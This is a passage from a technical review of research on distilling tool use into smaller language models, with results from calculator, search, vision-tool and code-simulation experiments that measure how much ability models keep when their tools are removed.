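The smallest agent scored 21.9%, about the same as a reasoning student three times its size, which scored 21.2%. This match depends somewhat on the setup. The larger student scored 24.6% when it had the passages, and the agent scored only 19.9% with one candidate per step. The evidence is stronger for larger models. The 3-billion-parameter agent beat both 7-billion-parameter reasoning students even without the extra candidates, and the 7-billion-parameter agent beat the 39.5% that the teacher scored without tools.

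The extra candidates give the agents more computation, so Kang and colleagues also applied voting to the same number of attempts by a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student. The student still scored higher than the agent on MATH, a benchmark of college-level problems, and lower on the harder AIME competition problems. Voting barely helped on factual questions, as one would expect when the fact isn't in the model's weights.

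Agents did best where the tools do something that small models do badly. On arithmetic problems with large numbers, the 1.5-billion-parameter agent scored 60.6%, against 51.0% for the reasoning student. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 45.6%, while the reasoning student scored 23.8% without passages and 37.6% with them.

But on MATH, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 67.8% and the reasoning student 72.6%. Some of these problems need an exact expression that a calculation doesn't provide. When one agent had to find the arcsine of −1/2, Python returned −0.5236, which is −π/6, but the agent answered 5π/6.

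Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 20.3% without tools and only 7.9% with them, because small untrained models often wrote code that was wrong or that the harness couldn't read. Distillation alone raised its score with tools to 28.0%. Starting from a version of the model specialized in programming made little difference, which suggests that the students mainly lacked practice at working through a series of calls, not knowledge of Python.

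The distilled agents keep their tools in all of these runs. The reasoning students are separate models trained on different text, so their scores don't show how well an agent would do without tools, and the share of its performance that it would keep can't be calculated. Kang and colleagues write that their method doesn't directly improve a student's core reasoning, but they don't test this.

### Tools that the base model used badly

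Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Tool-Use Elicits Reasoning for Spatial Intelligence*, found a similar gap between having tools and using them well. Their scaffold, S-Agent, answers questions about the layout of a scene shown in several images or a video, such as whether a shelf is to the left of a telephone. A model that reads images and text decides what evidence it needs. Tools then find the objects and estimate their depth, and other modules count or measure the objects or compare their positions.

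On ViewSpatial-Bench, which tests whether a model can tell where things are from a particular viewpoint, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 45.6% to 60.0%. It raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B only from 42.2% to 44.1%. On MMSI-Bench, which requires combining evidence from several images, the scaffold slightly lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score, from 31.1% to 30.7%. Dai and colleagues observed that this model often had trouble choosing tools and handling noisy results.

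They then ran GPT-5.4 in the scaffold on 100,000 questions and kept the 51,596 runs that ended correctly. From these they made 292,391 training examples, some covering a whole run and others a single decision or tool call. With the tools connected, the trained student, S-Agent-8B, scored 41.6% on MMSI-Bench and 46.8% on ViewSpatial-Bench.

Better tool use probably explains only part of this gain. The student also practised on tens of thousands of spatial questions, and Dai and colleagues included the tools' observations in the loss, so the student may have learned to predict some of those observations. Dai and colleagues didn't test the student without tools.

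The results include a spatial model from SenseNova-SI, the project that supplied the training questions. This model is built on Qwen3-VL-8B and answers directly, without these tools. It scored 38.1% on MMSI-Bench and 51.2% on ViewSpatial-Bench, beating S-Agent-8B on the second. Training on spatial questions can evidently produce gains of this size without any tool use.

### Correcting a call before it runs

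Both studies used fixed recordings of a teacher. On-policy distillation instead corrects the student's own attempts, but when the student uses tools, the correction can come too late. If the student in the share-price example searches for "Apple 2010", the search runs and pages about phones enter its input before the teacher grades the query.

In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026), the teacher intervenes before a tool call runs. The student proposes a short stretch of text, and the teacher checks it token by token, keeping each token that is among its own most probable choices. The teacher replaces the first token that isn't with its top choice and discards the rest of the stretch, and the student continues from there. The harness runs a call only after the teacher has checked the student's whole turn.

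The student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities throughout its own turns, with the observations masked.

They tested the method on a 1.7-billion-parameter student with a search tool and a 2-billion-parameter student with a tool for zooming in on images. After distillation, each student received the same amount of reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the best of four attempts at each question, averaged over the benchmarks.

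| Training | Search | Image zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.7% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation first | 32.1% | 67.2% |
| Distillation with calls corrected before they run | 34.6% | 70.0% |

Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Another test gives stronger evidence that the tool calls themselves matter. Park and colleagues retrained the image student with the teacher correcting everything except the text inside tool calls. Before reinforcement learning, the student averaged 50.0% accuracy on V*, a benchmark of fine visual detail, compared with 61.1% for full correction and 57.9% for ordinary on-policy distillation.

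Corrections inside tool calls made up only 0.82% of the tokens in the student's turns, but a small error in a call can matter a great deal. If the coordinates are wrong, the tool returns the wrong part of the image, and the student bases everything afterwards on it.

Under this method, the student's bad calls never run, so it doesn't see their results and gets no practice at recovering from them until reinforcement learning begins.

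### Learning a tool's documentation

Shemla and colleagues showed with industrial maintenance tools that training can replace a tool's documentation in the prompt, though the tool still has to run.

*TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool its own token in the model's vocabulary. The model learns to produce a tool's token from its documentation, to produce the documentation from the token, and to make the right calls for a user's request. It is then trained on worked examples of reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards the correct format, tools and parameters.

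On 765 test requests from the same collections as the training data, 61.3% of the trained model's answers exactly matched the reference calls, compared with 54.0% for a system that looked up documentation and passed it to a separate model. On a different collection, the scores were 26.0% and 16.6%, respectively.

The model relies more on practice at making tool calls than on memorized documentation. Accuracy fell to 43.8% when Xu and colleagues left out the practice, but only to 59.7% when they left out the exercise of writing the documentation from memory.

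It isn't clear how much the trained model still relies on documentation. Xu and colleagues write that it needs none once trained, but elsewhere they describe it as choosing a tool and then consulting that tool's documentation to fill in the parameters. When they made it write the whole call in one step, accuracy dropped to 43.4%.

The industrial maintenance study by Shemla and colleagues also suggests that practice helps. Another model graded the students' plans from 1 to 5. A student trained only on facts about the tools averaged 2.59, and one trained only on example plans averaged 3.90. These scores come from only 30 test scenarios.

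Training on the tool catalogue also lowered accuracy on 100 general multiple-choice questions, from 84% to 67% for one model and from 75% to 46% for another.

One question in the benchmark is which failures of a particular chiller its sensors could detect. The correct plan has four calls: find the chiller's identifier, list its sensors, fetch its known failure modes, and match the two lists. A trained student can write this plan without seeing any tool descriptions, but it needs the maintenance system to return the lists. Shemla and colleagues mostly graded plans without running them. In a ten-scenario pilot where they ran the plans, 70% succeeded.

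Before training, an operator could have disabled the model's tool use without disconnecting any tools, because hiding their descriptions was enough to stop the model from choosing the right ones. After training, the model may still call a tool that the operator has stopped mentioning but left connected.

### Reconnecting the tool

Anyone who reconnects a tool through the same interface gets back the agent's full ability at once, with no further training.

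Kang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with first-thought prefixes. Someone with a copy of its weights would need only a Python interpreter, a searchable copy of Wikipedia and a simple harness to reach 29.1% on the eight benchmarks. With the same tools, the untrained model would reach 7.9%. Distillation therefore makes disconnecting the tools easier to undo, even if it does not help the student work without them.

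The replacement tools have to resemble the originals. Luo and colleagues point out that a student learns to act within the interfaces and observations its training data contains. Small differences may not matter much. When Xu and colleagues changed the names and descriptions of tools and parameters in their test set, accuracy fell only from 61.3% to 58.3%. But a model trained only on a first batch of tasks scored 15.5% on a second batch that introduced new tools, and further training raised this to about 60%.

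A masked loss gives the student little training signal for doing the tool's work itself, so that ability probably stays mostly outside the weights. A student that has learned to multiply with Python still can't reliably multiply large numbers without it, and one that has learned to search still lacks the facts it would have looked up. This is an inference from the training objective, not a measured result, and practice with the tools may also have improved what the student can do alone.

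## Taking the tool away from a model trained to use it

Testing a tool-trained model with the tool disconnected shows directly what the model can do alone. A course project at Stanford University did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, a player given 49, 41 and 73 can reach 17 with 49 + 41 − 73.

The experimenters trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on 4,900 solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter teacher had used a calculator. They then ran reinforcement learning on three copies of this model, rewarding correct solutions. One copy never had the calculator during this stage, one always had it, and one lost it gradually. A fourth model was not trained on the teacher's solutions and never had the calculator. The table shows how often each model solved puzzles from a set of 50 new ones, in one attempt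 and within eight.

| Training | One attempt, no calculator | One attempt, calculator | Eight attempts, no calculator | Eight attempts, calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the calculator | 36.8% | 48.4% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| Always had it | 3.6% | 54.3% | 21.2% | 72.1% |
| Lost it gradually | 36.8% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| No teacher, no calculator | 55.3% | 58.8% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The copy of the model that had always had a calculator during training scored 54.3% with it and 3.6% without it. The copy that had practised without a calculator scored ten times as high as the first copy when neither had one.

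### Calling a calculator that isn't there

Part of this collapse happened because the model still wrote calculator calls in about two thirds of its attempts, even though the test prompt no longer offered a calculator. The first and third copies wrote none in 800 attempts each. During training, the harness had paused the model after every call and pasted in the result, so the model had no practice at continuing without a result. In one attempt at the puzzle above, it opened 135 calls, ran out of space and never gave an answer.

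The project's write-up treats that attempt as a correct solution that the model failed to submit. But the model also got the arithmetic wrong, since the expression in the first call, 73 − 49 − 41, equals −17. Habit probably doesn't explain the whole loss across all attempts either. Even if every success came from the one-third of attempts that contained no call, the model would have solved only about 11% of those, well below 36.8%.

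The collapse occurred only when a model had learned from a teacher that often used the calculator and then had the calculator during reinforcement learning. The copy that learned from the same teacher but had no calculator during reinforcement learning did not collapse. Another model always had the calculator but did not collapse either. It had learned from solutions written by a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, which used the calculator in only about 1.5% of its attempts. This student scored 57.9% without the calculator, against 55.1% for an otherwise identical model trained without one. The 7-billion-parameter teacher had used the calculator in about 47% of its attempts, and its students averaged five or six calls per puzzle when they had access.

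Learning from the teacher also seems to have damaged skills the small model already had. The model that skipped this stage scored 55.3% without a calculator, slightly more than the tool-trained copy scored with one.

### Withdrawing the calculator gradually

The third copy had the calculator in every attempt at the start of reinforcement learning, in steadily fewer as training went on, and in none during the last third. This prevented the collapse. The copy's average reward kept rising after the calculator was gone, from 0.420 to 0.485, which the experimenters take as evidence that the model had learned to do the arithmetic itself.

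That is hard to accept because the control, a copy that never had the calculator, also reached 36.8%, so practice alone could account for the result. With eight attempts, the gradual copy led by about five points, but each score has a margin of error of at least 12 points. When the experimenters gave the calculator back, the gradual copy scored 48.8%, almost the same as the copy that had never trained with one. In a sample solution, the gradual copy multiplied 44 by 19 and got 876 instead of 836. Gradual withdrawal kept the model from depending on the calculator, but it isn't clear that the model learned to do any of the calculator's work itself.

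The comparison uses only 50 puzzles and one training run per condition. The fall from 54.3% to 3.6% is much too large to come from the choice of puzzles, but a second training run might have produced a smaller fall.

### Models that keep their tool-free scores

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, report the opposite result with a method called CARL. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to use search and Python, then tested them without either. The larger model scored 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, down from 91.6% before training, and 74.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, up from 74.2%. The smaller model's scores also changed by no more than 0.3 points.

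CARL uses the same basic reward as the Countdown project, a correct final answer, but divides the credit differently. It splits a run with one tool call into three segments: writing the call, extracting what matters from the result, and answering. A critic, a small network attached to the model, estimates the chance of a correct answer at each boundary. Each segment's credit is the change in that estimate from the start of the segment to its end.

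Suppose the estimated chance of a correct answer starts at 0.3. A good search raises it to 0.7, the model then lowers it to 0.4 by copying the wrong date from the page, and a wrong final answer takes it to 0. The three segments receive scores of +0.4, −0.3 and −0.4. If the whole run shared one score, training would discourage the good search along with the copying error. A search on a question the model could already answer barely changes the estimate, so its score is close to zero.

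The trained model became more selective about when to use a tool. The 7-billion-parameter version used one 38.6% of the time on questions that the original model could sometimes answer unaided, and 97.8% of the time on questions that the original model could not answer unaided. On the first group of questions, a model trained with Search-R1, an earlier method that does not split runs this way, used a tool 82.6% of the time.

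In a second test, Kumar and colleagues forced the model to make a tool call on 200 questions that the original model could sometimes answer without one, and replaced each result with useless output.

| What the tool returned | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search results | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| A passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
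| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

CARL's larger model scored 2.5 points lower when the tool returned an empty result, but it could still continue. In Countdown, the model received no reply at all, which stopped many attempts.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that training with segment-level credit does not create dependence on tools. Their tests support only the narrower claim that the models kept abilities they already had. The original 7-billion-parameter model could solve 97% of the GSM8K test questions unaided in at least one of five attempts, and it could also sometimes answer the forced-call questions. Neither test measures how well the models work without tools on questions that used to need one. The researchers also did not run the same tests on a Search-R1 model, so the credit scheme may not be the reason the scores held up. The models were also 6 to 14 times larger than the Countdown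 model, and they had not first learned from a teacher that called tools heavily.

### When rewarding right answers multiplies calls

Reinforcement learning alone can strengthen a model's habit of calling tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python, rewarding only correct answers. During training, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per competition problem.

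Their explanation is that calls cost the model nothing. A call is worth making if

gain in the chance of a right answer × reward > cost of the call.

Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the model solves a problem 98% of the time alone and 98.5% of the time with Python. If calls carry no penalty, training favours Python for a gain of half a percentage point. If each call subtracts 0.05 from the reward, using the tool has to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points to increase the expected reward.

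When Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers, the model's average number of call rounds across three benchmarks fell from 5.1 to 1.7. Its accuracy fell by only about one point, so most of the calls had evidently added little. But the experiment did not disconnect Python, so it shows how the habit of calling it grows and leaves open how much ability the model would lose without it.

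Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, did run that test. Their penalty applies only to correct solutions, and only on problems that the model solves in more than a fifth of its attempts. On GSM8K, it cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calls from 0.83 per problem to 0.02 while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. When all calls were refused, a model trained with the penalty beat one trained without it by 4.8 points on AIME 2024. Fang and Sun interpret the lead as evidence that reasoning has moved into the weights. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model already led by 3.3 points with Python allowed. A model may also score badly because it keeps trying, out of habit, to make calls that the harness refuses, as in Countdown.

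Rewarding only right answers doesn't always increase calling. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derive a simple condition for when it does. Let I be the share of runs that use a tool, C the success rate of those runs, and D the success rate of runs without one. In their idealized model, the share changes at the rate

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D).

If half of all runs use a tool and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 60% of the time, tool use increases at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. If the success rates are swapped, it falls at the same rate. Tool use therefore grows when a calculator reliably helps a very small model with arithmetic.

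Hu and colleagues trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter vision model, first on records of runs with image-zoom and Python tools, then on right answers alone. The version whose records had one call each ended up using tools on 75% of test questions, while the version whose records had four or more calls used them on only 5%. When the tools were removed, the first version's score stayed at 67.7% and the second's rose from 66.2% to 68.9%. A model can therefore call tools on most questions without losing accuracy when they are removed, so an operator can't judge how much a model depends on tools from how often it calls them.

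### Splitting the improvement in two

Testing at the end of training also leaves open where an improvement came from. In their study of models that crop and enlarge images, Ma and colleagues tested each model with and without the tool at 21 points during training. They call the difference between the two scores the tool gap. Then

change in tool-available accuracy = change in tool-free accuracy + change in the tool gap.

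They divide the gap further by looking at which answers change when the tool is available. A gain is a question the model gets right with the tool available but wrong without it, and a harm is the reverse. Gains and harms are each split by whether the model called the tool, which gives four categories. "Schema" means the description of the tool in the prompt, which can affect an answer even if the model never calls the tool. The figures below are invented.

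| Out of 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 50 | 65 |
| Call gain: put right after a call | +10 | +8 |
| Schema gain: put right with no call | +2 | +1 |
| Call harm: spoiled after a call | −6 | −3 |
| Schema harm: spoiled with no call | −4 | −1 |
| Right with the tool on offer | 52 | 70 |

Accuracy with the tool available rose by 18 points. Accuracy without it rose by 15, and the gap between the two widened by 3. The model got fewer questions right only when the tool was available, but the gap still widened because the number it got wrong only when the tool was available fell by more.

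The real results resemble this example. Ma and colleagues added up the sizes of the two changes over all of training, and the tool gap accounted for 30% of the total in one model and 22% in the other. In both models the harms shrank, while the gains levelled off or fell. The second model had learned to crop and zoom before the experiment. Its tool-free accuracy rose faster than its tool-available accuracy, so the tool became less useful to it.

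Each term in the table is also a product of three quantities. Suppose that after training the model called the tool on 20 of the 35 questions it got wrong without the tool, and that 8 of those calls led to a right answer. The call gain is then 35/100 × 20/35 × 8/20, or 8 in 100. Separating the factors shows whether a model calls the tool too rarely or uses it poorly. Ma and colleagues examined 99 questions that the first model got wrong both before and after training despite calling the tool. It had cropped the wrong area in 52 cases and misread a good crop in 37. In the other 10, the target was still too hard to make out.

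Tools can hurt performance on text problems as well as image problems. Zeng and colleagues gave six open models Python on GSM8K problems that each model could usually solve without it, and average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 81.3%. Some of that drop is a selection effect, because they chose the problems by the models' tool-free scores, but the drop is probably too large for selection to explain all of it.

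*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) also reports a large tool-free gain. While a model trained with a zoom tool, its accuracy without the tool on V*, the test of fine visual detail, rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied two trained agents on four families of tasks and found little evidence that having tools consistently increased the number of problems they could solve.

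### Why tool-free gains need not come from the tool

Such gains can occur without the tool's work moving into the weights. In Ma and colleagues' control, twin models trained with and without the tool finished within a point of each other. Their tool-free accuracy also stayed close throughout, differing by less than two points on average across the 21 tests. Both had trained on about 15,000 image questions with a reward for right answers, which is enough to explain the improvement.

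The control can't show that the tool contributed nothing, because two models with the same average score can succeed on different questions. Cropping and zooming are also hard to absorb into the weights when they help by giving the model information it would otherwise lack.

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) took a model that could already use a zoom tool and trained it on questions about three-dimensional space. It used the tool in about 20% of attempts early in training and about 2% by the end, while its accuracy rose to 59.2%. A copy that could not use the tool in training or testing reached a slightly lower accuracy, 58.1%. Kim and colleagues suggest that early zooming helped the model explore, and that the benefit remained after it had mostly stopped zooming.

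A lead of 1.1 points is weak evidence for this, since differences between training runs could easily produce it. The first model could also still zoom during the test, and it did so in 2% of attempts, which could in principle account for the whole lead. Both models had also learned to zoom before the experiment began, so the comparison can't measure any abilities that had already moved from the tool into the weights.

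### Designing a removal test

A removal test needs a control model trained without the tool. Differences of one or two points are common in these studies, so each condition needs several training runs. The questions should include some that the original model could not answer unaided. Otherwise the test can detect lost abilities but not absorbed ones, which is the weakness of CARL's tests.

The prompt shouldn't describe a forbidden tool, since doing so lowered the scores of Ma and colleagues' models. Removing the description may not be enough, since the Countdown model kept calling a calculator that its prompt no longer offered. An experimenter can count these attempted calls or block them, as Kim and colleagues did in their tool-free condition by stopping the model from producing the marker that opens a call. Blocking the collapsed Countdown model's calls would have helped to show how much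 arithmetic it could do on its own. Anyone with a copy of the weights can block calls this way, so an operator shouldn't rely on a model's habit of calling a tool to keep an ability out of reach.

The model also needs to be tested with several attempts at each problem. On a single attempt, the Countdown model that had always had the calculator scored 3.6%, and the one trained without it scored ten times as high. Over eight attempts, the difference was only about threefold, 21.2% against 60.2%. Someone who can easily check answers, as with a Countdown puzzle, needs only one success, so for that person 21.2% is a better measure than 3.6% of what the model can still do without the calculator.

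## Training a model to do a calculator's or vision tool's work itself

A student model trained on trajectories with the tool's output masked is unlikely to learn to do the tool's work itself. To teach it that work, a developer has to include the work in the text the student learns to write. Developers have a commercial reason to try, because a model that answers directly is cheaper and faster to run than one that waits for tools. Researchers have trained models this way to do the work of algebra software, vision tools and the Python interpreter.

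### Writing algebra calls out as worked solutions

In *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced a trajectory's calls to SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra and calculus, with written derivations. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, prepared the training text, acting as solver, translator, judge and rephraser.

One of the problems describes two circles of radius 1 that touch each other, and asks how many circles of radius 3 touch both. The solver first wrote a plan and put the two centres at (0, 0) and (2, 0). A circle of radius 3 that touches a small circle from outside has its centre 4 units from the small circle's centre. If it encloses the small circle, the distance is 2. For a circle that touches both from outside, the solver called SymPy's equation solver with

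x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16.

SymPy returned the points (1, √15) and (1, −√15) and no explanation.

The translator received the tool's name, its description and the two equations, and solved the equations by hand. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 4x − 4 = 0, so x = 1, and putting that into the first equation gives y² = 15. The judge compared this answer with SymPy's. If the two had differed, the translator would have tried again, up to three times. Three more calls covered the other combinations of distances, which brought the total to six circles. The rephraser merged the plan and the derivations into one continuous solution that mentions neither SymPy nor code.

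The solver answered about 46% of 25,000 problems correctly, which left 11,600 solutions for training. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was already specialized in mathematics. It used no tools in any of the tests.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8% | 10.0% | +2.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2% | 43.1% | +1.9 |
| AMC | 51.2% | 52.4% | +1.2 |
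| MATH500 | 82.4% | 78.2% | −4.2 |
| GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.1% | −4.4 |

The gains on the harder competitions are small. A year's AIME has 30 problems, so 2.2 points is less than one problem. The losses on the easier benchmarks are more reliable, since 4.2 points on MATH500 is 21 questions. The experiment also did not train a control student on GPT-4.1-mini's ordinary solutions, so the gains may not come from SymPy at all.

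Huang and colleagues blame the losses on overcomplicated reasoning. In their example from GSM8K, a frog weighs 50 pounds, which is 20 pounds more than a bird. The trained student set up a variable for each animal, but wrote that a snake was 20 pounds heavier than the bird and got the total wrong. A calculator would not have prevented this misreading of the question. On an OlympiadBench problem, the training may have helped with exact calculation. The untrained model replaced √(2 × 256) with 16 and got a negative area, while the student simplified it to 16√2 and got the area right.

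Some tools were much harder to translate than others. The judge most often rejected derivations for inequalities and systems of linear equations, and accepted nearly all of those for factoring, definite integrals and finding a polynomial's degree. This acceptance rate measures how well GPT-4.1-mini can do the tool's work unaided. SymPy helped the solver reach correct answers, but for the derivations it served only as an answer key for selecting those that a language model could already write. When the translator failed three times, Huang and colleagues passed the bare call to the rephraser, which was told not to mention it. The result could then appear in the training text without any working from which a student model could learn the method. The training text is therefore probably weakest where the tool contributed most.

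### Turning measurements into sentences

*SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to vision. The model was given four tools, each backed by specialist vision models. One finds named objects in a picture, another traces their outlines, and a third estimates how far chosen points are from the camera. The fourth reports which way an object faces, or how the camera moved between two pictures. To find the farthest of three teddy bears, a model can use these tools to locate all three and estimate the distance to each, then compare the distances.

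The model first learned to use the tools from about 2,000 trajectories by a much larger teacher, with the tools' outputs masked, and then from reinforcement learning on about 10,000 tasks. It then produced about 42,000 trajectories that ended in correct answers.

A model with 397 billion parameters rewrote each trajectory as reasoning without tools. It first went through the calls in order, noting what each had returned and how that changed what was known so far. It did not see the correct answer at this stage, so it could not make up evidence to fit. It then received the answer and condensed the notes into a short argument, with instructions not to add any objects or measurements. For the teddy bears, the result might read: "The bears are about 1.2, 1.9 and 2.6 metres away, so the small one by the picture frame is the farthest." The student has to write this from the picture alone, and it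 can't reliably predict figures like "2.6 metres" for new pictures without learning to judge distance.

The student also trained on each trajectory in its original form, with the tool calls intact and the outputs still masked. The combined objective was

loss = tool-free loss + 0.5 × tool-use loss.

The prompt describes the tools only in the tool-use version, so the model learns to use tools when they are described and to answer without them otherwise.

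The main test was MindCube, a benchmark of questions about the layout of a scene seen from a few viewpoints. The original model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 29.3% without tools. After training, it scored 84.6% with the tools and 73.8% without them. The retained share is

(73.8 − 29.3) ÷ (84.6 − 29.3) = 44.5 ÷ 55.3 ≈ 0.80.

Without tools, this 8-billion-parameter student slightly outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with them, which reached 72.1%.

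### Training text that keeps or loses the tools

Zhou and colleagues also trained versions of the model on parts of this material. The scores below come from a 516-question benchmark they built to require several tools at once. The last column shows how often each version used any tool when tools were available, across all their benchmarks.

| Training text | Score without tools | Score with tools | Questions with a tool call |
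|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.3% | 66.5% | 99.3% |
| Final answers only | 52.7% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Tool-free reasoning only | 71.1% | 62.6% | 40.3% |
| Tool use only | 42.2% | 89.0% | 81.0% |
| Tool-free reasoning and tool use | 72.7% | 91.3% | 81.5% |

The version trained on final answers stopped calling tools, so giving it access to them did not change its score. The version trained only on tool-free reasoning still called tools on some questions, averaging 51 calls on each when there was no limit. The jointly trained version made fewer than two calls per question, with no loss of tool-free accuracy.

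Training on tool use alone raised the tool-free score by only 6.9 points, a retained share of 6.9 ÷ 53.7 ≈ 0.13. This is direct evidence that most of the ability a tool supplies stays outside the weights when the loss excludes the tool's outputs, a question that Kang and colleagues' experiments with search and Python left open.

Ordinary training on final answers, which contain nothing the tools returned, accounts for 17.4 points of the jointly trained model's 37.4-point gain. The tools' measurements contributed at most the other 20 points, because the student also learned from how a far larger model had put those measurements into words. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the difference by itself. A version trained on reasoning that was not based on tool outputs wrote over 5,000 tokens per question and scored only 45.0%.

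The most important result for an operator is that the jointly trained model scores 72.7% with its tools disconnected, which is higher than the original model scored with all four connected. The tool-free answers are also about a ninth as long as the tool-assisted runs, so a developer might well train this way purely to save money.

### Practising with the tool switched off

SpatialCLI creates its tool-free text before the final round of training. In Tool-to-Self, Cui and colleagues instead have the model practise doing the tool's work during reinforcement learning. They concluded from a preliminary experiment that ordinary training with tools would not be enough.

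The researchers ran their comparison of a tool-trained model with its tool-free twin four times. The gap between the tool-trained model's accuracy with and without tools peaked at 6.4 points, then shrank to 3.6. Its absorption rate is the share of tool-repairable questions that it could answer without tools but its twin could not. This rate fell from its peak to 0.14 on computation-bound questions and stayed near zero on information-bound ones. The reward did not encourage the model to keep what it had absorbed.

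How well the model absorbed the information-bound questions depended on image resolution. Absorption rose sharply once the decisive detail covered about one patch, the small square that a vision model processes as a unit. When Cui and colleagues gave the model larger versions of the images, it absorbed these questions almost as well as the computation-bound ones. A developer can therefore sometimes make a zoom tool unnecessary by enlarging the model's input before training, but only if the original photograph contains the detail. For the main training run, Cui and colleagues raised the resolution where this helped and dropped the questions that the model still couldn't absorb.

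The method uses three tools: a text reader, a chart reader and an object detector that crops the image. Training starts with questions that the student model gets wrong on its own but right when it is given the tools' outputs. A larger model writes example trajectories from these questions. The student learns to write the reasoning and the tool calls, as in ordinary agent distillation. It also learns to predict the tools' outputs, which get a tenth of the weight in the training loss.

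During reinforcement learning, the chance that the environment runs a tool call falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 500 of 600 steps, so about half the calls run at step 250. Suppose a question asks how much sales rose between two bars on a chart. If the call runs, the model reads the values 42 and 57 and answers 15. If it doesn't run, the model has to write the two values itself, and might write 42 and 55 and answer 13.

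The real chart reader still runs out of the model's sight, and training compares its output with the model's version:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × similarity of the outputs.

If the similarity is 0.9, the model earns 0.45 for a wrong answer based on a nearly correct reading. A reward for right answers alone would give it nothing, the same as for a wild guess. The Countdown project also withdrew its calculator gradually, but it had no such reward for getting the calculator's result right.

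The last component is self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model but is given the real values. This step applies only when the teacher answers the question correctly.

### What practice without the tool achieved

The student in these experiments was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Tested without tools, it beat a control model, trained from the same starting point by ordinary reinforcement learning, on all 13 benchmarks. On the 11 benchmarks that Cui and colleagues average, the student scored 74.3% and the control 70.8%. The student led by 6.1 points on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, and by 11.9 points on V*, the test of fine visual detail. The V* lead overstates the method's benefit, because ordinary training had lowered the control's score there from 78.5% to 73.3%. The student's gain over the original model was 6.7 points. The best score by a model that still used tools was 88.2%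 on each of these two benchmarks, compared with the student's 81.2% on OCRBench and 85.2% on V*.

Ablations show which parts of the method matter. Without the early training on tool outputs, the average fell to 71.5%. Switching the tools off abruptly at step 250 gave 72.5%. A version that penalized each call instead of withholding the tools averaged 71.9%. Its absorption rate on computation-bound questions was 0.13, about the same as ordinary training with tools in the preliminary experiment, compared with 0.42 for the full method. This counts against Fang and Sun's view that a penalty on calls moves reasoning into the weights, at least for vision tools. A penalty discourages calls but doesn't teach the model what the tool would have returned.

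Cui and colleagues also trained a student on the same examples by distillation from a model that saw the tools' outputs, without the gradual withdrawal or the similarity reward. This student averaged 73.0%, so over half of the lead over the twin may not require either.

They then tested whether training had added new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable. In a pass@k test, a model gets k attempts at each question and passes if any of them is right. If training had only made correct answers more likely, the original model should catch up as k grows. It was still behind at k = 256 on all three benchmarks they tried, and the gap widened on MathVision, a set of maths problems with pictures. The test compares the student with the untrained model, not the twin, so it can't separate the effect of the tools from that of 600 steps of practice. It is also weak evidence on MME, one of the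 three benchmarks, because the questions have yes-or-no answers and a model that varied its answers at all would almost certainly pass within 256 attempts.

The trained model still writes tool requests after the tools are removed. In Countdown, many attempts failed after such requests because the model had never learned to continue without a reply. Here the model writes the reply itself. When Cui and colleagues switched off tool execution and removed the prompt's guidance about the tools, average accuracy fell by less than 1.6% in relative terms. An operator therefore can't conclude from unanswered tool calls in a log that the model has failed at the task.

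### Simulating a program line by line

A Python interpreter is a harder tool to replace, because a program can run for millions of steps and one mistake can spoil the result. *CWM* (2025) introduced a code world model, a language model trained on records of Python programs running. After each line of code, it writes the new values of the variables. If a loop starts with y = 1 and adds y × i to y for i = 0, 1 and 2, the model writes y = 1, then 2, then 6. The method depends on writing out these steps. When the model had to predict a function's return value without them in this format, it did worse than with ordinary prompting.

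In *Debugging code world models* (2026), Rahmani found that a code world model correctly predicted the output of short programs 85.0% of the time on the CruxEval-O benchmark and 91.4% of the time on HumanEval. Almost half of the HumanEval failures happened because the record of the program's run exceeded the 8,000-token limit.

Errors accumulate as programs get longer. If each step goes wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in t steps is

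1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, a run of 100 steps fails about 10% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps about 63%. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) applies this calculation to small simulated worlds. A language model that predicted each step got none of 24 20-step runs exactly right, while ordinary code got all 24 right.

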